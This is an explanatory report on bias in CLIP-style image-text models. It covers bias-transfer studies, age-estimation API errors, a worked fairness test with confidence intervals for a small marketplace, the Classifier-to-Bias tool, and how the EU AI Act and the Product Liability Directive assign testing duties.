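Google adjusted SigLIP 2's data before training to reduce bias, so everyone who downloads the model benefits without an extra step. Tschannen and colleagues tested whether models link random objects with men and found the least bias in the largest SigLIP 2 model, which was 4.9 points from an even split. For the ViT-B/16 models, which are cheaper to run, the gap fell only from 35–37 points to 17–20.

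This is the best evidence that a developer can reduce a bias for all later users at once. It applies to one kind of bias that the developer chose in advance, and customers who pick a smaller model to save money get less of the improvement. Google's figures also can't be compared with those for the other methods, because Tschannen and colleagues did not report MaxSkew or the rate of crime-related labels.

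### From the model's bias to the user's results

A low bias score protects users only if it predicts how biased the model will be in their own work. Researchers use the term "bias transfer" for bias that carries over from a pretrained model into later uses, and two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about it.

Ghate and colleagues studied zero-shot search with two versions of CLIP and with BLIP-2. They began with portraits from the Chicago Face Database and blended faces within each group to get 1,000 pictures for each of six groups, such as Black women and Asian men. For every face, they measured whether its embedding was closer to pleasant or unpleasant words:

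$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{a})-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{b})}{\text{sd}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{x})}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the face's embedding, $A$ holds the 25 most positive words, $B$ the 25 most negative, and sd is the standard deviation. Black women's faces were closest to the negative words and Asian women's to the positive ones.

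Next they used each face as a search query, retrieved the 500 closest of about 20,000 words, and averaged how pleasant people had rated those words. If bias carries over, faces with a low $d$ should retrieve unpleasant words. Ghate and colleagues ran 114 analyses of this general kind, some with text as the query, and found an average rank correlation of 0.83. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.)

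A high correlation is unsurprising here, because both measurements use the same cosine similarities. A face that is close to "abusive" and "rude" in the first step will retrieve similar words in the second. Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the correlation varied between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, for example, it was only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. Some of the 114 analyses were baselines that involved no social group and tested whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. However, the average correlations in the experiments on bias were similar, at 0.78 to 0.91.

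The finding still matters for people who use a model without further training, because any bias in the embeddings passes directly into the search results. But the analyses compare faces within one model, so they don't show that switching to a model with a better published score will give fairer results.

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) compared systems like those developers build on top of CLIP. From 29 OpenCLIP models, they chose ten with similar accuracy on ImageNet but different amounts of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, by training a small network between them, using identical training data and settings. The resulting systems could write captions and answer questions about pictures.

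They then checked whether more biased CLIP models had produced more biased systems. Using several measures of bias and several attributes, including gender and skin tone, they calculated 28 rank correlations. Most were weak, and the strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. In 28 tests, chance would typically produce one or two p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, but there were none. A CLIP model that did better on lighter-skinned people didn't reliably lead to a system that did the same.

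However, the test could easily have missed a moderate link, because with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The study shows that bias in the original model is a poor predictor in this set-up, but it doesn't show that this bias has no effect.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the ten systems became alike because they all had to fit the same unchanging language model. They found that the average similarity between the systems' representations of a set of pictures rose from 0.940 before the extra training to 0.994 after it. Any remaining differences in bias might then be mostly noise. This would explain the weak correlations, but it would not mean the systems are fair, because the correlation would still be near zero if all ten shared the same large bias.

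The two studies are compatible, because Ghate and colleagues tested models as released and Ramos and colleagues tested models after further training. Someone who types labels into a hosted form is using a model as released, so a developer's repair would affect their results directly, as would any bias the developer had missed. A company that trains a captioning tool on top of CLIP is closer to the situation Ramos and colleagues studied. They cite earlier work in which the data for the extra training mattered more than the original model's bias, unless those data were scarce or biased themselves. A good test result for CLIP is therefore weak evidence that the company's finished tool is unbiased, which is a reason to ask whoever deploys the tool to test it.

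### Bias that depends on the pictures

Even if a model isn't trained further, its bias score for a whole dataset may not apply to a particular user's pictures. Ramos and colleagues tested this on 4,614 pictures of people. They grouped the pictures by CLIP's own embeddings and found five clear themes. For each of the 29 models, they measured how unequally it found the right captions for men and women, first over all the pictures and then within each theme. They then compared how the models ranked overall with how they ranked within each theme.

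| Pictures | Rank correlation with overall gender bias |
|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 |
| Music | 0.29 |
| Walking | 0.16 |
| Sports | −0.01 |
| Guitars | −0.12 |

Only the correlation for watermarked photographs was statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. Part of the disagreement between rankings may be noise, because some themes could have had little more than 100 pictures. The results for skin tone were similar, though, with a clear correlation only for watermarked photographs.

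A developer can test more themes than these five, but doesn't know which themes a customer's collection will contain. A music magazine that chose among these 29 models by their overall gender score would have been no more likely to get one that was fair on its images of guitarists than if it had picked at random.

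## What API customers and non-experts are able to check

The music magazine could settle the matter by running the models on its own photographs of guitarists, if it has enough access to the models and its staff know how. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examines the position of businesses that rent AI as a service. Amazon was advertising such services as "AI with no machine learning (ML) skills required".

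### Three kinds of AI service

Lewicki and colleagues sort these services by how much skill the customer needs and how much control the customer keeps.

| Service | What the customer does | Skill needed | Customer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML platform | Uploads data and chooses what to predict; the platform builds a model | Some knowledge of AI | The training data and a few settings |
| AI API | Sends images or text to a model that the provider has already trained | Programming, but not necessarily AI | Little or none over the model |
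| Fully managed service | Uses a finished product, such as one that screens job applicants | Minimal | Almost none |

In this scheme, Roboflow's hosted CLIP is an AI API, while a search tool built on CLIP that a shop manager rents is closer to a fully managed service. Lewicki and colleagues left out models that people download and run themselves, including those on Hugging Face, but thought some of their points might also apply to them.

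The services that require the least skill tend to be the hardest for customers to check. Lewicki and colleagues used Microsoft's AutoML platform to build models from three public datasets about people, then compared the model the platform picked as best with the others it had built. They measured bias as the gap between groups in how often a model gave the favourable answer. On German credit data, the platform's choice was up to 12% more biased between the sexes than an alternative, and they found fairer models that were only slightly less accurate. Google's AutoML service returned only the winning model, so its customers could not have made this comparison.

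An API customer can send test images and count the mistakes, but has no rejected models to look through. Providers of fully managed services often let outsiders try only a restricted demo. Their products may also chain several models, so a customer who sees a wrong result can't tell which model caused it.

### Age estimates from four companies

Lewicki and colleagues tested age-estimation APIs from Amazon, Baidu, Face++ and Microsoft to show what a customer's own test might find. They sent the APIs faces from UTKFace, one of the collections Berg and colleagues had used, and recorded the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates were off.

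The results looked fairly even when sorted by race alone. Amazon's average error was between 7.2 and 9.2 years for all four race groups, and Microsoft's was between 5.2 and 5.9. Lewicki and colleagues saw no obvious differences, although Baidu's error was 5.3 years for Asian faces and 7.9 for Black faces. They then split each group at the age of 60. The table gives the error in years for people under 60, then for people 60 and over.

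| Service | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.9 / 20.0 | 6.3 / 18.5 | 4.7 / 15.7 | 5.3 / 16.8 |
| Baidu | 3.7 / 10.8 | 5.4 / 15.7 | 4.6 / 14.8 | 5.5 / 14.9 |
| Face++ | 6.1 / 8.8 | 8.5 / 9.4 | 8.2 / 8.4 | 9.1 / 7.0 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 / 11.2 | 4.3 / 11.2 | 4.0 / 9.2 | 4.2 / 11.2 |

Amazon's age estimates for older Asian people were wrong by 20 years on average. This did not show in the overall figures because people aged 60 or over made up a little under a quarter of the faces, judging from the averages. Lewicki and colleagues write that every service did worse on the older group, but Face++ did better on older White faces than on younger ones.

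Most of the difference in the table comes from age, whatever the person's race. The combined effect of race and age is clearer among children under 15, for whom Face++ had an average error of 3.2 years if they were Asian, 11.4 if Indian, 13.1 if Black and 13.6 if White. A test by race alone would have shown only a two-year gap between Asian and White faces. An age estimate can't fall below zero, so errors above 11 years in young children must mostly be overestimates. A website that relied on the service to keep children out could mistake many of them for adults.

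These tests did not include CLIP, and the companies may have changed their services since. The lesson about combining groups still applies to CLIP, but it is harder to act on. An age-estimation service always performs the same task, so its provider could have run this test before selling it, whereas CLIP's host doesn't know what task the customer will use it for. There is also no fixed list of groups to compare. Lewicki and colleagues point out that they could equally have compared people with and without glasses, headwear or facial tattoos.

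Some questions have no right answer to test against. Baidu and Face++ both sold beauty scores. Baidu gave each face one score, while Face++ gave two, supposedly from a man's and a woman's point of view. CLIP can also score a face against "an attractive person". A customer can check whether these scores favour one group, but no set of labelled photographs can show that they are accurate.

### Training data, versions and silent updates

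An API customer usually can't see what data the model was trained on or how the provider evaluated it. Lewicki and colleagues found that marketing pages promised quality and accuracy without making clear how well the services performed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of a system may be unaware of risks that its suppliers built in. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or it may not know that it created a risk. The risk may also come from a combination of parts and appear only in use. CLIP's unpublished training data is an example of the first, and a zoo's system applying its animal labels to visitors is an example of the third.

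Customers may not be able to tell from a service's name which model it runs. "CLIP" covers several models, and their biases differed widely in the tests by Al Sahili and colleagues. A published audit is useful to customers only if they know which of these models the service uses.

The host can also change the model after a customer has tested it, so the test results may no longer apply. Lewicki and colleagues warn that providers may update a service without the customer's knowledge, and Amazon advertised its APIs as "continuously-learning".

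People who download a model can prevent it from changing by keeping the same copy. On Hugging Face they can also request one exact state of a repository by its commit hash, a code that identifies it. Checking that the copy is genuine is harder. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations on the site had verified their identity, and that only 0.2% of 63,182 model repositories contained changes digitally signed by the person who made them.

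An API customer can at least detect when the service changes. The same CLIP model gives the same similarity for the same picture and text, apart from tiny rounding differences. A customer could save a few pictures and prompts with their scores and send them again every week. If Roboflow's sample dog scored 0.273 against "a photo of a dog" one week and 0.241 the next, something in the service would have changed. The customer would not know whether the new version was better, but would know to repeat any earlier tests. A customer with stored embeddings would also have to embed every picture again, because embeddings from different models can't be compared.

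### How people choose and test a model

According to Lewicki and colleagues, little is known about who typical customers of AI services are or how much they understand about machine learning. The evidence about people who reuse downloadable models is better, though most of the people studied are engineers.

Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 of the people who had published the most models on Hugging Face, all of whom rated their deep-learning skill as intermediate or expert. Most used popularity to help choose a model, and one said that "lots of downloads" made a model a good starting point. Automated traffic inflates download counts, so a high count is a weak reason to trust a model and doesn't show that anyone has tested it for bias. *HugSelect* (2026) argues that keyword searches and popularity filters aren't enough to choose a model well, because users also have to weigh licences, hardware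 and quality.

The engineers typically tested a few candidate models and compared the results. Ten of the twelve complained of missing details, such as what data a model was trained on. Nine said that a model's actual performance often differed from what its publisher claimed, which they could notice because they had run their own tests. A shop manager who used the same model without testing it would have had to rely on the publisher's claim.

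Several of the engineers valued hosted APIs because they made it easier to try a model. But one engineer would not use Hugging Face's hosted service with sensitive data, because Hugging Face would then control where the data went. A clinic or school might have the same objection to sending real pictures for a test, and it would learn less from testing with substitutes.

Accuracy tests do not always compare results across groups of people. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness. Others had found a bias by chance or started an assessment with an informal conversation at work. Studies published after 2023 more often describe established procedures, and some companies now have specialist staff. But organisations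 in finance, recruitment and healthcare often listed fairness testing as a requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

This is progress, but it may not have reached small deployers. The review covers industry practitioners, and a business that uses an API because it has no AI staff is unlikely to have a fairness team. The evidence is also mostly self-reported. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

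Researchers have begun to include other kinds of workers in their studies. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is based on interviews with 19 people who build on existing language models, including four designers and two marketing professionals. They had to judge product-specific qualities that were often hard to define and that standard benchmarks don't measure. Someone who writes their own list of image labels has much the same problem.

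### Whose job it is

Engineers who supply the parts of a system often expect the person at the end of the supply chain to check it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people with AI expertise about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. Many acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was beyond their power or somebody else's job. One, who built translation demonstrations from ready-made components, said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels.

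That view assumes that the client can do the work. The translation engineer expected the next user of his system to be an engineer who understood bias. A customer who bought an API because it required no such knowledge may assume that the supplier has already dealt with bias. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each organisation can plausibly blame another and poor records make failures hard to trace. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) likewise concludes from the work of Widder and Nafus that people take responsibility for the components they control and may ignore harm elsewhere.

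This problem gets worse as a company gains customers. One participant knew all his current clients but doubted that he could keep track of what 10,000 clients did with the software. Another preferred distributing software to people who had signed up with an email address, because the company could then contact them. API hosts already have their customers' email addresses and could write to them when the model changes.

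A client asked an engineer's team to build what it called object tracking for a garment factory. While preparing the training data, the engineer watched the client's videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept putting the project off until the client withdrew. With a CLIP-style model, the client could have typed "a worker resting" without needing a team to look at the videos first.

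The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. Widder and Nafus found participants partly through existing contacts, and 26 of the 27 were men. They also interviewed suppliers of AI, so the study provides little evidence about whether customers feel responsible.

### A test that a small deployer could run

Suppose a small online marketplace wants to block profile photographs of people in their underwear. It uses a hosted CLIP model with the labels "a portrait of a clothed person" and "a person in underwear". The owner is worried that the filter will wrongly block more women than men. A workable test would go like this:

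1. Fix the labels and their exact wording, and record the model version if the host discloses it.
2. Collect photographs that users have really uploaded, including dark and blurred ones, and make sure that some of them should be blocked.
3. Have two people label every photograph separately, before either sees the model's answers.
4. Send the photographs through the same service that the website will use.
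5. Count the mistakes for each group, keeping wrongly blocked photographs apart from wrongly allowed ones.
6. Use some of the photographs to choose a threshold, and the rest to check how well it works.
7. Send doubtful cases to a person, and give users a way to appeal.

If the two people often disagree in the third step, the rule is unclear and the model can't be expected to follow it. The test has to start again if the owner later rewords or adds a label, since adding the label "child" greatly changed OpenAI's results.

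The owner also has to decide which mistakes to compare. Lewicki and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants because its false alarm rate differed by race. Its maker replied that it was fair by another measure, how often its predictions of reoffending were right. For the marketplace, the obvious figure to compare is the share of acceptable photographs that the filter blocks.

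Say the owner tests 50 acceptable photographs of women and 50 of men. The filter wrongly blocks 9 of the women's (18%) and 4 of the men's (8%). The gap is 10 percentage points, and women's photographs are more than twice as likely to be blocked. With $p_w$ and $p_m$ for the two rates and $n$ for the number of photographs in each group, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$(p_w-p_m)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n}+\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n}}$$

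This gives a difference of 10 percentage points, plus or minus 13. The data are consistent with a filter that blocks women's photographs at a rate anywhere from 3 points lower to 23 points higher than men's. The next table shows how the interval would narrow if the owner tested more photographs and found the same two rates.

| Photographs per group | Gap found | 95% interval for the true gap |
|---|---|---|
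| 50 | 10 points | −3 to 23 |
| 100 | 10 points | 1 to 19 |
| 200 | 10 points | 3 to 17 |
| 500 | 10 points | 6 to 14 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many photographs. The owner would need nearly 700 photographs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. Even if the filter makes no mistakes on 50 photographs, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

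Testing fifty per group can't establish that a filter is fair, but it is still worth doing because it can reveal very large failures. Some earlier audits found gaps that would be obvious without a confidence interval, such as CLIP's 51-point gap between skin tones in Meta's video study.

The age-estimation results are a reason to check combinations of groups too, which requires many more photographs. If a quarter of the 50 women are over 60, the owner has only 12 or 13 older women and has to look for more. Deciding who belongs in which group is also difficult. Guessing from appearance leads to the same errors that Hall and colleagues faced, so it is better to ask people, if they are willing to say.

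The owner might automatically block photographs that score above 90% for "a person in underwear", allow those that score below 40%, and have a person review the rest. If the site gets 1,000 uploads a day and 15% fall between those limits, reviewing the 150 pictures at 20 seconds each takes 50 minutes. Miller and colleagues found that CLIP can be confidently wrong, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of the automatic decisions.

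None of these steps requires training in machine learning. Someone who can't program could put 200 photographs through a web form such as DeepInfra's in an afternoon or two and do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. The owner does need to know that the test is worth running and have time for it. For some fully managed services, the customer would also need the supplier's permission.

### Classifier-to-Bias

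The marketplace owner started with a suspicion about women's photographs. A user with no particular suspicion, and no labelled images, has to find out what to test. For this situation, Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, built a tool that starts from a written description of the task and the list of classes. It works as follows:

1. A language model suggests, for each class, what might affect accuracy. For "birdhouse" it suggests shape, among other things, with the values "rectangular", "cylindrical" and "spherical".
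2. The language model writes a caption for each value, such as "A photo of a spherical birdhouse".
3. A search finds 20 images for each caption, either with the Bing search engine or by using CLIP to search a public collection of 12 million images.
4. The classifier labels the images, and the software calculates its accuracy for each value.
5. The software gives each value a bias score, which is its accuracy minus the average accuracy for the other values.

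With $A_b$ for the accuracy on images with value $b$, and $n$ for the number of values, the score is

$$\phi_b=A_b-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c\neq b}A_c$$

If a classifier recognised 90% of rectangular birdhouses, 80% of cylindrical ones and 40% of spherical ones, the score for "spherical" would be 40 minus 85 (the average of the other two), or −45 points. The tool needs only the classifier's answers, so in principle it could test a model behind an API.

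Guimard and colleagues tried the tool on a face-analysis model and four ImageNet classifiers, none of them a zero-shot CLIP model. Some of the findings would be useful to users, such as that one classifier was worse at recognising minibuses at night. They then checked how many biases the tool could find among those measurable from labels in two datasets, CelebA for faces and ImageNet-X for objects. For comparison, they ran B2T, an earlier method that requires labelled images.

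| Dataset and method | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, new tool with Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| CelebA, B2T | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-X, new tool with CLIP search | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet-X, B2T | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |

The ImageNet-X rows are for one of the four classifiers, and results for the others were about the same. The new tool needs no labels and found more of the known biases than B2T did, but it missed about four-fifths of them. On ImageNet-X, it got the direction of a bias wrong as often as right. A user who acted on a wrong result might look for more pictures of the kind that the classifier already handled well.

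The score may be slightly too low. Software matched the tool's wording to the datasets' labels, and it could have missed some genuine matches or paired phrases with opposite meanings. The datasets also don't label every possible bias, so the tool may have found real ones that the labels couldn't confirm.

Poor images are a more serious problem. According to the supplementary material for *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, fewer than half of the images found by the search matched both the object and the value in the caption. With only twenty images, one extra mistake also lowers accuracy by five points, the smallest gap that the researchers counted as a bias. The method is meant to work without labelled pictures, but its results on ImageNet agreed better with those of a second AI model, used as a check, when the researchers drew images only from labelled pictures of the right object. The agreement score,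 which can run from −1 to 1, rose from 0.20–0.32 to 0.40–0.48.

Some of the language model's suggestions were useless. They included age as a possible bias in a classifier for the attribute "young", and testing the "lighthouse" class on pictures with no lighthouse. The model can also miss biases that nobody has written about.

If testers use CLIP to select the pictures of spherical birdhouses they then test it on, they will tend to get pictures it already classifies correctly, and its accuracy will look too high. Searching with Bing avoids at least that direct circularity.

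A programmer could run the tool, but the marketplace owner probably couldn't without help. It consists of research code, a language model and an image search, and it outputs a long list of scores with many false leads. Guimard and colleagues had non-experts in mind, but tested the method on datasets, not with such users.

*CUBIC* (2025) also looks for biases without a list of candidates, but it needs embeddings and the classifier's decision boundary, which an API that returns only labels doesn't provide. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes an explanation, tests it with experiments on the classifier and revises it based on the results. The agent then summarizes its findings in one sentence, for example that a dog classifier prefers white dogs, which is much easier for a non-expert to use than a table of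 bias scores.

The first step of Classifier-to-Bias is the easiest for a non-expert to use. The marketplace owner could describe the filter to a chat assistant and ask what kinds of acceptable photograph it might block. The assistant might suggest sportswear, beach holidays and breastfeeding. The owner could then collect 50 real photographs of each and count how many the filter blocks.

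## Who has to check before deployment: law and proposals

The law seldom requires a shop owner to test an image filter, although testing takes only an afternoon or two. What the law does require depends largely on the labels. For example, an online clothing shop in the European Union with 20 employees might pay for a hosted CLIP endpoint and sort its product photographs with the labels "shoes", "coats" and "bags". Later it advertises a sales job, and the manager sends the photographs from 300 applications to the same endpoint with the labels "a reliable employee" and "an unreliable employee". The model is the same, but under EU law the second set of labels creates a high-risk AI system and probably makes the shop responsible for certifying it.

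### Product photographs and job applicants under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets most of its duties according to what an AI system is for. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives employment screening, credit scoring and biometrics as examples. Sorting photographs of coats is not on the list, so at first the shop only has to help its staff learn about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed even that duty in July 2026. Companies now have to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Nobody has to test the sorter, which seems reasonable when the worst result of filing a coat under "bags" is a lost sale.

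For high-risk systems, the Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and then supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer, which uses a system in its work, has fewer duties. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an existing AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. This could make the shop a provider, even though a manager who has only typed two labels might expect it to be a deployer. Arguing that the endpoint was only a component and not a system would probably not help, because the shop would then have built the screening system itself.

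As provider, the shop would need risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside inspector. The provider must also show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose and look for likely biases in the data behind it. The shop can't examine CLIP's unpublished training data and has no evidence that a face shows whether someone is reliable, so if it assessed the system honestly, it would have to end the project.

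The Act has an exception to these duties for narrow procedural tasks, which could include sorting applicants' attachments into "certificate", "CV" and "portrait". The exception never covers systems that profile people, so it wouldn't apply to labelling applicants "reliable employee".

Other labels could be illegal outright. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from faces or other biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment. Labelling applicants as "a happy person" or "an angry person" would therefore be risky whatever the test results. The Act also bans systems that categorise individuals by inferring their race from biometric data.

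If the shop bought a finished screening product, the vendor would be the provider and the shop only a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the shop would then have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants about the system. If it controlled the input data, it would have to ensure the data were relevant and sufficiently representative. It would also have to monitor the system and stop using it if it appeared to present a risk. But Article 26 does not explicitly require deployers to compare results between groups before they start using a system. The Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights applies mainly to public bodies and some private services, such as credit scoring, so an ordinary shop would not have to do one.

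| What the shop does | Its role under the AI Act | Who has to look for bias before use |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts product photographs | Deployer | Nobody |
| Screens applicants with its own labels | Provider, and also deployer | The shop |
| Screens applicants with a finished product | Deployer | The vendor |

Official guidance on such cases was incomplete in mid-2026. A consultation on which systems are high-risk opened on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). A month later, guidelines on how suppliers and their customers divide responsibilities were still in development, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

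### Whether CLIP is a general-purpose AI model

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. If CLIP is such a model, its developer might have to give the shop some documentation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for applying this definition. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate either language, or images or video from text.

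OpenAI's original CLIP fails both parts. Its best version trained for about two weeks on 256 processors, each with a top speed of about 125 trillion operations a second. Even if all of them had run at top speed throughout, the total would have been

$$256\times14\times86{,}400\times1.25\times10^{14}\approx3.9\times10^{22}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is less than half the threshold, and real training runs fall well short of top speed. Some larger and newer CLIP-style models may exceed the threshold, but a model that returns only embeddings or scores still doesn't generate language, images or video.

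The Commission says it gives weight to language because models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also makes exceptions, so a model that fails the rule of thumb still counts if it is unusually general and competent at many distinct tasks.

There is a reasonable argument that CLIP is such an exception. The Act's definition doesn't mention generating anything, and people use the same CLIP model to find boots in a shop, trigger alerts from security cameras and filter training data. But all of these uses consist of comparing pictures with text or with other pictures, and CLIP does little better than chance at tasks such as counting. The Commission's worked examples include models for chess, weather and music, but none that resembles CLIP. The more natural reading is that a model that outputs only embeddings or scores falls outside the rules. However, the guidelines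 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

The answer may make little difference to the shop. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to tell companies that build on their models about the intended tasks, acceptable uses and training data. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. OpenAI could probably use the exemption for CLIP, although the licence on the weights is less clear than the licence on the code.

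Even with the exemption, OpenAI would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content by August 2027, the deadline for a model as old as CLIP. The summary would give outsiders some new information about the 400 million pairs, but it would not include a test for bias. The Act's specific duty to evaluate and mitigate a model's risks applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, which is over 250 times the estimate for CLIP.

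The classification matters more for a company such as Cohere, which sells embeddings from a model that is not open-source. If that model counted as general-purpose, Cohere would have to give its customers the documentation.

### What suppliers owe the shop

As the provider of a high-risk system, the shop could demand help from two kinds of supplier. One is the company that first supplied the AI system, probably the host, which must cooperate with the shop under Article 25. The Digital Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes documentation, "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. The shop could reasonably ask for the bias results that hosts such as DeepInfra leave off their pages, and for the exact version of the model.

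A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not make its system high-risk. One sentence in the terms of service might be enough, even if the manager never reads it. OpenAI's model card might also count, since it puts every deployed use out of scope, but it doesn't use the Act's categories and OpenAI doesn't run the endpoint. The opt-out makes sense for a host that charges a fraction of a cent per picture and can't prepare documents for every customer's planned use. But a shop that goes ahead with a high-risk use anyway still has all the provider's duties, and it loses the right to the supplier's help.

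The shop also needs a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI model, tool or component for its high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the shop needs to comply. People who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI would therefore be exempt if CLIP is an ordinary open-source component, but could need an agreement with the shop if CLIP is a general-purpose model. The exemption would probably not apply to a host that sells access, because it is not offering its service under a free licence.

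The Digital Omnibus made both of these supplier duties enforceable with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms, but a 20-person company may still have trouble getting a large cloud provider to negotiate.

Lewicki and colleagues objected that an early draft of the Act did not properly account for how AI services reach their customers. One company may supply thousands of customers with different uses, and small customers may lack the information, skill or power to fix a system they don't control. The amended Article 25 partly addresses the lack of information, although the opt-out limits this, and it does not address the lack of skill.

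### Later dates, and systems already in use

None of the high-risk duties apply to the shop yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the arrival of standards, but CERRE reports that the legislators preferred fixed dates.

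Until December 2027, the shop can screen applicants without the AI Act's risk management or conformity assessment. The Act's bans still apply, as do general laws on data protection and discrimination. An applicant rejected because of her ethnicity could sue, whatever software the shop had used. But discrimination law mostly applies after the harm, and the applicant would first have to find out that a model had scored her photograph.

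The high-risk rules apply to systems already in use by the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If the shop started screening in November 2027 and changed nothing, it could continue indefinitely without a conformity assessment.

It is hard to say what counts as a significant change in zero-shot classification, and the amended Act doesn't mention labels. In OpenAI's tests, adding the label "child" sharply reduced how often the model assigned harmful labels to images of young children, though a regulator used to conventional software might see a new label as a minor setting. Choosing labels is nearly all of the shop's design work, so there is a strong case for treating a new list as a new design. If the host replaced the model without telling the shop, that might also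 trigger the rules.

The July 2026 changes removed one obstacle to voluntary testing. Data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive information, including ethnicity, health and religion, which made it risky for a company to collect the records needed to compare groups. A new Article 4a allows any provider or deployer to use such information to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also can't give other parties access, which could make it hard for a small shop to bring in an outside auditor.

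The shop could keep applicants' answers about their ethnicity in its own records and send the host only the photographs. It wouldn't need Article 4a to compare men with women, because sex is not one of the especially sensitive categories. The article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

### When free software causes an injury

A different EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

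Suppose the clothing shop's owner also sells an app, built on a free copy of CLIP, that tells blind people what is in front of them. The app identifies a bottle of drain cleaner as apple juice, and a customer drinks from it. If a court finds the app defective, its seller has to compensate the customer, even if the error came from CLIP and the free model came without a warranty. OpenAI would have a good defence if it had released the weights outside a commercial activity, though whether a company's free release meets that test could be disputed. A host that sold the app's maker access to CLIP would be more exposed, because a company that commercially supplies a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

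This gives the app's maker a good reason to test, but it gives the shop almost no reason to test its applicant screening, because the directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination alone. The shop also has little reason to test how it sorts product photographs, since a mistake there would rarely injure anyone.

### Rite Aid, IntelliVision and Colorado

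The United States has no federal law that lists high-risk AI uses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it used these powers against a company that had deployed image software, and in 2024 against a vendor. Both cases concerned facial recognition, not CLIP, and both ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the FTC's claims.

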